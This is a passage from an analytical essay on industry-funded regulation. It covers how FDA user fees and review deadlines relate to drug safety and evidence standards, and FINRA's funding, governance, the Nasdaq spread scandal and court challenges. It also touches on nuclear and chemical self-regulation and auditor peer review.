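The industry replies that the talks cover timing and resources, not the standard a drug has to meet. According to BIO (2026), fees "do not change any safety standards" or compel the FDA to take short cuts. This is correct as a description of the law, because Congress sets the approval standard separately and the FDA can meet a target date by rejecting a drug on time. Judging whether deadlines have nevertheless changed the FDA's decisions requires evidence on approvals and safety.

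The distinction is less clear in practice because the letter also covers evidence. It would expand a program that helps companies develop new ways to measure whether treatments for rare diseases work. It would also make "real-world evidence", such as data from routine medical care, part of ordinary reviews. Neither change lowers the legal standard, but both could influence what reviewers come to accept as meeting it.

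The goals also affect how reviewers spend their time. In fiscal year 2024, the FDA's main drug centre handled 4,028 meetings with companies under the program, including requests it answered only in writing, compared with 115 new applications. Some of these meetings probably prevent badly designed trials, which benefits patients as well as companies. But when the FDA promises more meetings, its staff have less time for work that no company requested.

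In this round, companies accepted fee changes they had not sought and a larger reserve than they wanted, so they do not dictate the agreement. A more serious weakness of the process is that patients, and the insurers and taxpayers who buy the drugs, have no comparable place in the negotiations. The minutes also cannot show which demands the FDA never made because it expected companies to refuse.

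## Whether user fees have changed FDA decisions

User fees began in 1992 together with target dates for decisions, so either or both could explain later changes in how the FDA approves drugs.

User fees may simply have paid for more reviewers. In that case, reviews should have become faster, but drugs reviewed quickly should be no more dangerous than others. The target dates for finishing reviews may also have put reviewers under pressure. If so, approvals would cluster just before those dates, and drugs approved then would have more safety problems later than other drugs. Finally, the FDA may have come to accept weaker evidence from the companies that fund it. Approvals would then rest on fewer or poorer trials, regardless of their timing, and a larger share of applications would succeed.

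### Faster reviews

Between 1993 and 2001, the median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 months to 6 for priority drugs, according to *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Over the same period, the staff reviewing drugs and biological products grew from 1,300 to 2,300 full-time posts.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, examined 662 approvals from 1979 to 2002 and found that review times were already falling by 2% a year before 1992, when user fees began. They estimate that the first user fee law accelerated the decline by 6–7% a year and the second by 3–4%. These estimates include the effects of anything else that sped up reviews after 1992.

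Reviewers who ran short of time evidently did not always approve the drug. The FDA can also meet its target for a decision by sending the company a letter listing the problems it must fix, which starts another round of review. Of the standard applications approved in 1998, 54% were approved in the first round, compared with 37% of those approved in 2001. The median approval time for standard drugs with new active ingredients rose from 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2000 and 2001.

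### Approvals just before the deadline

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated that after the FDA adopted a six-month review target for priority drugs, the agency was about eight times as likely to approve a drug still under review in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992.

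After the target for reviewing standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997, the peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. This is strong evidence that the target dates affected when the FDA approved drugs. If approvals had peaked in the twelfth month because a thorough review takes about a year, the peak should have stayed there.

The effect on safety is much less certain. In March 2008 Carpenter and two other researchers reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if it led to the drug's withdrawal from the market or to a "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label.

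FDA officials disputed the data, and Carpenter responded with a 151-page memo and corrected figures. The corrected rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near deadlines and 5% for the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had also missed many. The corrected rates amount to only about 13 drugs approved near deadlines and 11 others, so a few disputed cases could change the comparison considerably.

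The 2012 study covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It compared the safety of drugs approved in the last two months before the target date with that of drugs approved at other times, adjusting for the disease, the number of existing treatments, the drug's priority status, the company's experience and the year of application. Drugs approved in those two months had about 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are so rare. The study's standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32.

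FDA economists again objected. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 study contains clear data errors and omits obvious influences on safety. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The economists were defending their agency's record, but Carpenter was also defending earlier work. Because there were so few safety problems to count, both results depend heavily on how each side classified particular drugs.

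Even with perfect data, the comparison would be hard to interpret. The drugs approved at other times include many that the FDA had first sent back with a request for more information, and their makers may have supplied new trials or analyses before approval. These drugs could have turned out safer because reviewers saw more evidence, rather than because reviewers were less rushed.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the final steps of a review suffer most when time runs out. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and that they rushed to finish drug labels. Drugs reviewed under target dates were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Those approved in the last two months before the target date may have been even less likely to, but that difference was statistically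 significant in only one of two analyses.

### Adverse reactions and withdrawals

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, examined how quickly the FDA reviewed 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, rather than how close each review came to its deadline. Doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious reactions to these drugs within two years of approval, including 17,797 deaths, according to AHRQ's summary, *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. AHRQ is a federal health research agency that helped fund the study.

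Olson found that a review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reports of deaths, after adjusting for how widely each drug was used, its novelty, whether it was launched abroad first, and patients' age, sex and medical conditions. Average review times fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–1992 to under 17 months for those approved in 1996–2001. If the relationship is causal and holds steadily across that range, the faster reviews raised reports of serious reactions by about 17%.

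However, a report of a reaction does not prove that the drug caused it. The FDA also tends to speed up its review of drugs for patients with few alternatives, who are often very ill and may fare badly on any treatment. Olson's controls reduce this problem but probably do not remove it.

Withdrawals are a clearer sign of safety problems, but there are very few of them. According to GAO, six of the 193 new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, as were nine of the 259 approved between 1993 and 2000. The rate rose from 3.1% to 3.5%, but at the old rate there would have been about eight withdrawals in the later period instead of nine.

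Comparing shorter periods shows larger changes but is less reliable. For drugs approved in successive four-year periods from 1985, the withdrawal rates were 4.4%, 2.0%, 1.6% and 5.3%. Both critics and defenders of the fees could cite these figures, since the rate fell when the fees began but more than tripled after 1996. The FDA objected that the eight-year comparison showed no real increase and that the small number of withdrawals distorted the four-year figures. GAO replied that its analyses were appropriate and that both comparisons showed a rise.

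GAO's count also ended before some drugs were withdrawn, such as the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker withdrew in 2004. Philipson and colleagues allowed for the shorter time newer drugs had been on the market and still found no statistically significant difference in withdrawals before and after the fees. They acknowledge that with so few withdrawals, their test could easily have missed a difference.

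Wolfe (2014), writing in the BMJ, cites a later study in which both new black-box warnings and safety withdrawals had become more common since 1992. Better safety monitoring, which user fees began to fund after the 2002 renewal, could account for some of this increase.

### Years of life gained

Patients can also suffer when a useful drug arrives late. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh this harm against the harm from unsafe drugs. They concluded that faster access under the user fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

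To estimate the benefit, they worked out how much later each drug would have reached the market without the laws. They then used the drug's sales to estimate what the earlier arrival was worth to its maker and to patients. The total was between $14 billion and $31 billion, which they converted into years of life at $100,000 per year.

The study thus calculated the benefit by converting a sum of money into years of life, without counting patients who lived longer. The result depends heavily on the conversion rate. The 2005 version of the study also considered a value of $300,000 per year of life. At that rate, the 2008 benefit shrinks to between 47,000 and 103,000 years, and the lower figure no longer clearly exceeds the harm. Sales are also a doubtful measure of a drug's value when patients and doctors cannot easily tell how well it works.

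To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues assumed that without the user fee laws the FDA would never have approved any of the drugs later withdrawn, and that those drugs had helped nobody. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm. But the estimate includes only reported deaths, and many adverse reactions go unreported. It also leaves out about 16,000 reported hospitalizations that did not end in death, and any harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Their description of the estimate as "an extreme upper bound" is therefore too strong.

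The user fee laws probably did more good than harm if the drugs that arrived sooner were about as valuable as their sales suggest. But this calculation measures the combined effect of the extra reviewers and the deadlines, so it can't show that the FDA chose the best deadlines. Longer deadlines with the same number of reviewers might have kept most of the benefit and avoided some of the harm.

### The evidence behind approvals

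The evidence that companies must provide has changed more clearly than the rate of withdrawals. Since 1962, companies have had to show in "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug works, which the FDA usually took to mean at least two randomized trials. In 2020, Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim traced how this standard softened. The share of approvals supported by two pivotal trials (the main tests of whether a drug works) fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to about 53% in 2015–2017, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, which continues the analysis to 2024.

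*Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* found a similar decline among 273 drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017. Newer approvals relied on fewer pivotal trials, and those trials had less rigorous designs. But the trials also lasted longer, so the evidence did not weaken in every respect.

The share of reviewed drugs that the FDA approved also rose, from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. This could be because the agency became more lenient or because companies learned from their meetings with the FDA how to prepare better applications.

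In a 1998 survey by the campaign group Public Citizen, FDA medical reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years (Lurie 2002, *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*). Knowing how often managers overruled reviewers before 1992 would be more revealing.

Congress and the FDA deliberately made the approval rules more flexible, so user fees alone cannot explain the weaker evidence behind approvals. The accelerated approval program lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate marker, such as a laboratory measurement, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in later trials. Other programs speed up drugs that might fill an unmet need or that show early promise. Over half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 used at least one special designation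 or faster pathway, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

Patients pushed for some of these changes, especially people with AIDS in the 1980s and early 1990s. The drugs have changed too. More of them treat rare diseases, for which a company may struggle to find enough patients for a second trial. The FDA often accepts limited evidence for these drugs, even though most of their applications are exempt from the application fee.

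The fees may still have contributed indirectly, because lawmakers attach other measures to the bills that renew them. Congress created the fast-track program in 1997 and the breakthrough program in 2012, each in an act that also renewed the user fees. More than a quarter of new drugs approved since 1997 have used the fast-track program, and more than a fifth of those approved since 2012 have used the breakthrough program.

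Weaker evidence at approval leaves more questions to answer later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a study with data to April 2025, cites research showing that drugs approved through faster pathways more often need safety actions afterwards, such as new warnings. The faster pathways may still be justified, since patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept more risk. But the FDA then depends more on companies finishing their trials after approval, when those companies are already selling the drug.

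### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain. Whether reducing plaque helped patients think or function better was in dispute, and the FDA's outside advisers had judged the evidence insufficient. The agency gave Biogen nine years to complete a confirmatory trial, as *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* notes.

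Investigators for two U.S. House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen. FDA staff had not properly documented all their contacts with the company, and the agency and Biogen had jointly prepared a briefing document for the outside advisers. Biogen's part in writing it was a serious flaw in the process because the advisers were supposed to give an independent view.

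The role of user fees is harder to determine. The fee agreements encourage frequent meetings between the FDA and companies, which may make this kind of collaboration seem normal. But patient groups also campaigned for the approval, and some FDA officials appear to have believed that the drug worked. An agency funded entirely by taxes could have made the same decision for those reasons.

### Separating the money from the deadlines

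According to AHRQ, Olson found little connection between user fees and adverse reactions after accounting for the speed of review. Any added risk therefore seems to come mainly from faster review, not from any other effect of industry funding. However, drugs reviewed under the fee program are also newer than the others, so the comparison could mix the effect of fees with other changes during the 1990s.

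Researchers from the University of Michigan and Harvard found that the fee program itself had no effect on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). This could still be consistent with the sharp fall in approval times after 1992 if the extra reviewers sped up approvals and it did not matter who paid them. Congress could then have achieved the same speed with public money.

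The same researchers found no sign that the fees led the FDA to favour larger companies, though comparing larger companies with smaller ones cannot rule out leniency toward the whole industry.

Regulators also rush approvals when no fee agreement requires it. Approvals cluster at the end of the month and the end of the year, according to a Cato Institute research brief, which estimates that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The brief suggests spreading approvals more evenly or giving some of the drugs approved in busy periods a second review before they go on sale, neither of which would require changing who funds the regulators.

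User fees give the FDA more reason to meet its formal target dates, because poor performance could make the next renewal of the fee program harder. But Congress could tie public funding to the same targets, or keep the fees and allow more time for reviews.

The clearest effect of the money itself was on how the FDA divided its staff. The fees could pay only for drug review, and the law also required the FDA to spend a minimum amount of public money on it. Officials could not tell until the end of each year whether they had met that minimum, so they regularly spent more to be safe. They also had to find money for pay rises that Congress had not funded. Between 1992 and 2000, the number of full-time posts in drug and biologic review rose from 1,277 to 2,346, while the rest of the agency shrank from 7,736 to 6,571, according to GAO. By 2002 the FDA was inspecting medical device manufacturers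 less often, and it no longer routinely inspected those that made lower-risk products.

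## FINRA and other self-regulatory organizations

Brokerage firms both fund FINRA and help govern it, whereas drug companies help pay for the FDA but do not sit on a board that runs it. Almost any firm that wants to deal in securities for customers has to join FINRA, which oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people registered to work for them.

### Rules, examinations and discipline

FINRA consults its members when it writes rules, then files each proposal with the SEC. Approved rules carry the force of law, and the SEC can change or delete them later. FINRA's staff check whether firms comply. In 2025 they carried out 970 examinations of firms selected by risk and worked on more than 6,500 examinations prompted by a particular concern.

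When FINRA's enforcement department suspects a violation, it can bring a case before FINRA's own hearing officers. Employees of brokerage firms help judge some of these cases. The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA body with members from inside and outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. FINRA can impose fines, order a firm to repay customers, and suspend or permanently exclude firms and individuals. In 2025 it barred 187 people, suspended 235 and expelled one firm.

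### Where the money comes from

The table shows FINRA's 2025 revenue, as reported in its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It leaves out investment returns and $881 million in transaction fees that FINRA collected to cover the SEC's charges.

| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees, after rebates | 990.9 | 57% |
| Charges for services such as registration and examinations | 386.5 | 22% |
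| Work under contract, mainly for exchanges and a shared trading database | 285.6 | 16% |
| Fines, including surrendered profits | 77.6 | 4% |
| **Total** | **1,740.6** | |

Regulatory fees depend mostly on a firm's revenue, its trading and its number of registered staff. FINRA's board proposes fee changes, which the SEC publishes for comment.

FINRA could operate for some time without its members' fees because it holds a reserve of $2.3 billion, enough to cover about 16 months of spending. The reserve, built mainly from the sale of FINRA's stake in the Nasdaq stock market, earned $222 million in 2025.

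FINRA's board returned $150 million to member firms that year, about 13% of the regulatory fees it would otherwise have kept. FINRA's staff shrank from about 4,200 to 3,700, largely through voluntary buyouts. FINRA attributes the cuts to efficiency, and they do not prove that oversight weakened. But governors from member firms have a direct interest in lower fees, and the rebates do not go to the investors whom weaker oversight would harm.

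An overseer that keeps the fines it imposes may be tempted to punish too much. FINRA limits this temptation by assuming in its operating budget that it will collect no fines, and by ignoring them when it sets pay. Its board may spend the money on only four things:

- one-off investments that improve oversight or help firms comply;
- education for investors, firms and FINRA's own staff;
- investments that new legal, regulatory or audit requirements make necessary;
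- rebuilding the reserve if it falls too low.

FINRA spent $84.9 million on projects eligible for fine money in 2025, of which fines covered $74.2 million, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Much of the money went to examination software, market surveillance and systems that firms use to file documents. Fines pay for some things that members' fees or the reserve would otherwise cover, but they make up 4% of revenue, so they give FINRA little financial reason to be harsh or lenient.

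### Who sits on the board

On June 30, 2026, FINRA's board had 10 industry governors, 12 public governors and the chief executive. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, part of its by-laws, requires public governors to outnumber industry governors.

Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. A small firm has up to 150 registered staff and a large one at least 500. Each firm votes only for candidates from its own size class, so the many small firms cannot outvote the large ones for every seat. A board committee can nominate candidates, and others can get on the ballot by petition. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) listed one candidate for that year's large-firm seat and two for the small-firm seat.

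The large-firm candidate, Scott Curtis, is a senior executive at the brokerage Raymond James. He has chaired FINRA's board since February 2025, and his fellow governors reelected him as chair a month before the vote.

Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm or an SRO, but they may have had one in the past. The 2026 group included former executives of Morgan Stanley and Piper Sandler and two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading. People with these backgrounds know the industry well but may also share its assumptions. Investors have no vote on which governors represent them.

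### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

Public governors have a majority because of a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The NASD both owned and regulated Nasdaq, where dealers called market makers quoted a "bid" price at which they would buy shares and a higher "ask" price at which they would sell them. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask from any dealer, known as the inside spread, was a cost to investors.

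Most Nasdaq shares could trade in eighths of a dollar, so competing dealers should have quoted prices such as $20⅛ about as often as $20¼. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, including Apple. The gap between the best buying and selling prices for these shares was therefore at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at the quoted prices would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been an eighth. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or other ordinary influences on spreads, and raised the possibility that dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

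Newspapers reported the findings on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began quoting in odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Publicity may not have been the only cause, because at a meeting three days earlier an NASD executive had urged market makers to narrow their spreads. The speed of the change suggests that dealers could have afforded narrower spreads earlier.

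Brokers often sent orders to a favoured dealer, which matched the best price on the market even if its own quote was worse, so a dealer that improved its quote might attract little extra business. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that this practice and the economic characteristics of each share explained the missing eighths without collusion.

SEC investigators went beyond price data, questioning traders and listening to thousands of hours of recorded calls. The SEC's report on the NASD (1996) described a convention, taught by senior traders to junior ones, that dealers whose bid and ask prices for a share were at least 75 cents apart should change those prices only in 25-cent steps. Dealers who broke the convention got complaining phone calls, and some rivals refused to trade with them. The habit of sending orders to favoured dealers may explain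 why better quotes won little business, but not why dealers harassed competitors who offered them.

The same dealers behaved differently on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what they had to offer the public. There they used odd and even eighths about equally, and roughly 85% of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, but the SEC considered the convention harmful even without one.

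### What the NASD knew

In June 1990 members of the NASD's trading committee described the convention as an "ethic" and said dealers who narrowed spreads could expect phone calls. The committee decided this was a matter for a traders' trade association. In 1992 an NASD executive recommended in a memo that the NASD protect dealers from such harassment. Senior managers received the memo but did not investigate. After Christie and Schultz published their findings, the NASD publicly denied the problem and commissioned research to discredit them. Under one of its research contracts, the NASD could pay $1,000 to block publication of an economist's results.

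The SEC attributed much of this inaction to the influence of market makers, whose firms supplied a majority or a large part of the NASD's board and dominated the committees that mattered to them. Local committees of members decided whether to bring disciplinary cases, judged those cases and admitted new members. The NASD was slow to punish market makers that refused to honour their quotes or reported trades late, but much keener to pursue firms that used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders in ways that cost market makers money. The SEC took no position on whether those firms deserved punishment, but found the enforcement unbalanced.

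Most NASD members were not market makers, and they paid fees too, so the bias came more from market makers' control of the committees than from industry funding itself. The NASD also wanted Nasdaq to win business from the New York Stock Exchange, and treated wide spreads as a commercial problem instead of a possible violation.

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board and put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries. It agreed to stop letting members' committees decide whether to bring cases, and to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

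Changing the board did not immediately make dealers compete. New SEC rules in 1997 gave customers' orders more influence over the displayed price. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) still found signs of anticompetitive behaviour in quotes made after that change, with dealers using odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously. The NASD sold its remaining interest in Nasdaq by 2006. The sale removed the conflict between owning a market and policing it, which a new board alone could not do. In 2007, the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

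### Brokers who offend again

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary and complaint records in a free database called BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) analysed these records for 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, which included settled customer complaints as well as findings by regulators. Those with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

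FINRA could evidently identify many risky brokers in advance but let them keep working. However, a settlement does not prove wrongdoing, and barring every broker whose employer had paid to end a dispute would be unfair. The study also does not compare FINRA with a purely governmental regulator, which might have faced the same dilemma. Since 2022 FINRA has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside or accept other restrictions.

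Brokers can also ask arbitrators in FINRA's dispute forum to delete a complaint from their records. This protects brokers from false accusations, but customers who had already settled had little reason to attend the hearing and argue against deletion. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found in *Deleting Misconduct* that brokers who had won a deletion were about 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. If arbitrators had deleted only baseless complaints, these brokers should have been no more likely than others to offend. Some may have worked with riskier products or more quarrelsome clients, though that would also be useful for investors to know.

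In 2023 FINRA tightened its process for deleting customer complaints from brokers' records. When a broker requests a deletion in a case separate from the customer's, three randomly selected, specially trained arbitrators must all agree, and state regulators can attend and object. Comparing later misconduct among brokers who won deletions before and after the change would help show whether it worked.

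FINRA's disciplinary cases have been declining for years. They fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The law firm that counted the cases put total sanctions at $154 million, up 77%, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. That total is hard to reconcile with FINRA's own figures of about $78 million in fines and surrendered profits and $17 million in restitution. Even reliable totals would be weak evidence of how strict FINRA is, because fewer cases could mean either better conduct or less effort to find violations.

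### When firms police one another strictly

Firms have a reason to police one another when one firm's failure hurts them all. Suppose 50 companies run similar plants, and an accident at one would cost each of the others $200 million in lost business and new regulation. If mutual inspection cuts the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point, it saves the other 49 companies a combined average of $98 million a year. They may then be willing to impose costs that a careless member would not choose to bear.

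This also suggests that members will neglect to stop a practice that profits all of them unless a government body or public anger gives them a reason to. Wide spreads on Nasdaq benefited market makers at investors' expense, and a dealer that narrowed its spreads cut into its rivals' profits. The dealers policed one another strictly, but they did so to enforce a convention that harmed customers.

American nuclear operators come close to the favourable case. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how executives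 came to accept that an accident at any plant could threaten the whole industry.

INPO still needed the government. Its private inspectors had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting adequate change, because the owner could ignore them. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board directly, and the company's top executives left.

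Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was founded. The decline is encouraging, but it can't show how much INPO contributed, because federal regulation tightened in the same period and no comparable group of American plants operated outside INPO.

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster, a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety principles that its members had to endorse. In its early years, the program had no outside inspections, and the association did not expel members for failing to follow it.

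*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that the program made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Poor performers may have joined partly to improve their reputation, knowing that nobody would check.

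A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed the possibility that members differed from other companies to begin with. It estimated that plants in the program had about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside it. Plants reported their own emissions in both studies, so the figures may contain errors, but if members were more inclined to understate their pollution, those errors would make the program look better than it was. The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, so these results do not describe the current program.

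Both industries had a frightening disaster, but only the nuclear operators set up inspections with consequences, and they did so under a regulator that could close a plant. FINRA also has real sanctions and a government supervisor, but its members suffer less from one another's failures, because investors cheated by one broker will often move to another instead of leaving the market. FINRA therefore probably depends more on pressure from the SEC than INPO does on pressure from its regulator.

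### Is FINRA constitutional?

Several brokerage firms have argued in court that FINRA has too much power over them, whereas most critics of self-regulation assume it is too lenient.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage based in Salt Lake City, is the most persistent challenger of FINRA's authority. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that the firm had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. FINRA ordered Alpine to repay more than $2.3 million and to stop the practices. In April 2023 FINRA began an expedited case to expel Alpine for allegedly breaking that order more than 35,000 times, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

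Alpine made two alternative arguments in court. If FINRA is private, Congress has given it government power without enough supervision. If FINRA is part of the government, its officials are not appointed and removable as the Constitution requires.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. Expedited expulsions took effect immediately, so a firm could be out of business before the SEC considered its appeal. The court allowed the FINRA hearing to continue. One of the three judges would have stopped the hearing too, Sidley explains, because he thought FINRA's general approach to enforcement probably violated the Constitution.

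The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on June 2, 2025. FINRA moved the same day to change its rules so that the SEC would review expedited expulsions before they took effect, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, an analysis by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends clients in securities cases. FINRA also dropped the expedited case against Alpine.

The rest of the lawsuit returned to a district court in Washington. On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it, ruling that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. She relied on the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules and review its penalties. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, told Financial Planning that this review is "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on evidence gathered in FINRA's own proceedings (*Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).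 Alpine has appealed.

Eric Smith never registered with FINRA, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld its authority over him because he controlled a member brokerage firm. FINRA had barred him from the industry and ordered him to repay $130,000 that it found he had raised from four investors using misleading documents. Quinn Emanuel dates the ruling March 27, 2026, while InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) gives June 16.

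Smith also wanted a jury trial. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC must go before a jury to seek fines for fraud. The Sixth Circuit refused to decide whether the same applied to FINRA because Smith had not first raised the point with the SEC. But it said he "may well have been entitled" to a jury. Judge Eric Murphy questioned whether Congress can make people give up that right to work as brokers. He noted that brokers could once choose whether to join a self-regulatory body, but Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

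Compulsory membership makes FINRA's oversight more credible because firms can't choose a more lenient overseer, but it also makes that oversight more vulnerable in court. Boustead Securities and another member firm raised the jury argument and several others in an April 2026 lawsuit in Delaware. If courts accept the jury argument, FINRA might have to leave many fraud cases to the SEC and enforce mainly its own rules. The SEC would then need more staff and public money to do work that brokerage firms now pay for.

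## The US auditing profession, from peer review to the PCAOB

The firms that audit listed companies ran a largely voluntary system of self-regulation until 2002, whereas brokerage firms have to belong to FINRA. An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. The company pays for the audit, much as a bond issuer pays for its rating, so investors have good reason to want someone else to check the auditor.

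### How audit firms reviewed one another

In 1977, after a series of corporate bribery cases and failed audits, Congress held hearings on whether to regulate auditors. The profession's trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), headed off legislation by setting up its own system. About 1,200 firms joined its SEC Practice Section, including nearly all those that audited listed companies. Every three years, each member hired another firm to review its quality controls, such as its procedures for supervising staff and getting a second partner's opinion. The reviewers tested these controls by examining a sample of the member's audits, and then wrote a public report.

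A five-member Public Oversight Board monitored the reviews. It appointed its own members and staff and set its own budget, but its funding came from the Practice Section's dues. A new charter in 2001 initially capped that funding at $5.2 million a year, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

John Burton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, warned Congress in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching". A firm that criticized a rival might expect harsh treatment when its own turn came, but it might also win some of the rival's clients, so not every incentive favoured leniency. Some reports were critical. Ernst & Young's 2001 review of McGladrey & Pullen, for example, found inadequate checks in offices that had recently joined the firm. Charles Bowsher, the board's last chairman, told the Senate in 2002 that the early reviews had led to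 major improvements, but that people had come to see the process as "clubby".

Audit firms also had less reason to police one another than nuclear operators do. When an audit firm collapses, its clients must find another auditor, because the law requires listed companies to have one. The scandal may hurt the surviving firms, but they also gain those clients.

In 2000 a panel appointed by the board recommended that reviewers treat the board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client. The profession's peer review committee rejected the idea.

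### The funding dispute of 2000

Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, asked the Public Oversight Board to examine whether audit firms were following this and other independence rules. Two weeks after the board agreed, the SEC announced that an investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had found more than 8,000 violations. The board began planning reviews of the eight largest firms.

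On May 3, 2000, the Practice Section's director, David Brumbeloe (2000), wrote to the board that the section would not pay for the special reviews until it had agreed to them and all parties had accepted a work plan. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Lynn Turner on Legislation That Would Eliminate the PCAOB*, Turner later recalled that the firms had withheld all of the board's funding, but Brumbeloe's letter covered only charges for the special reviews.

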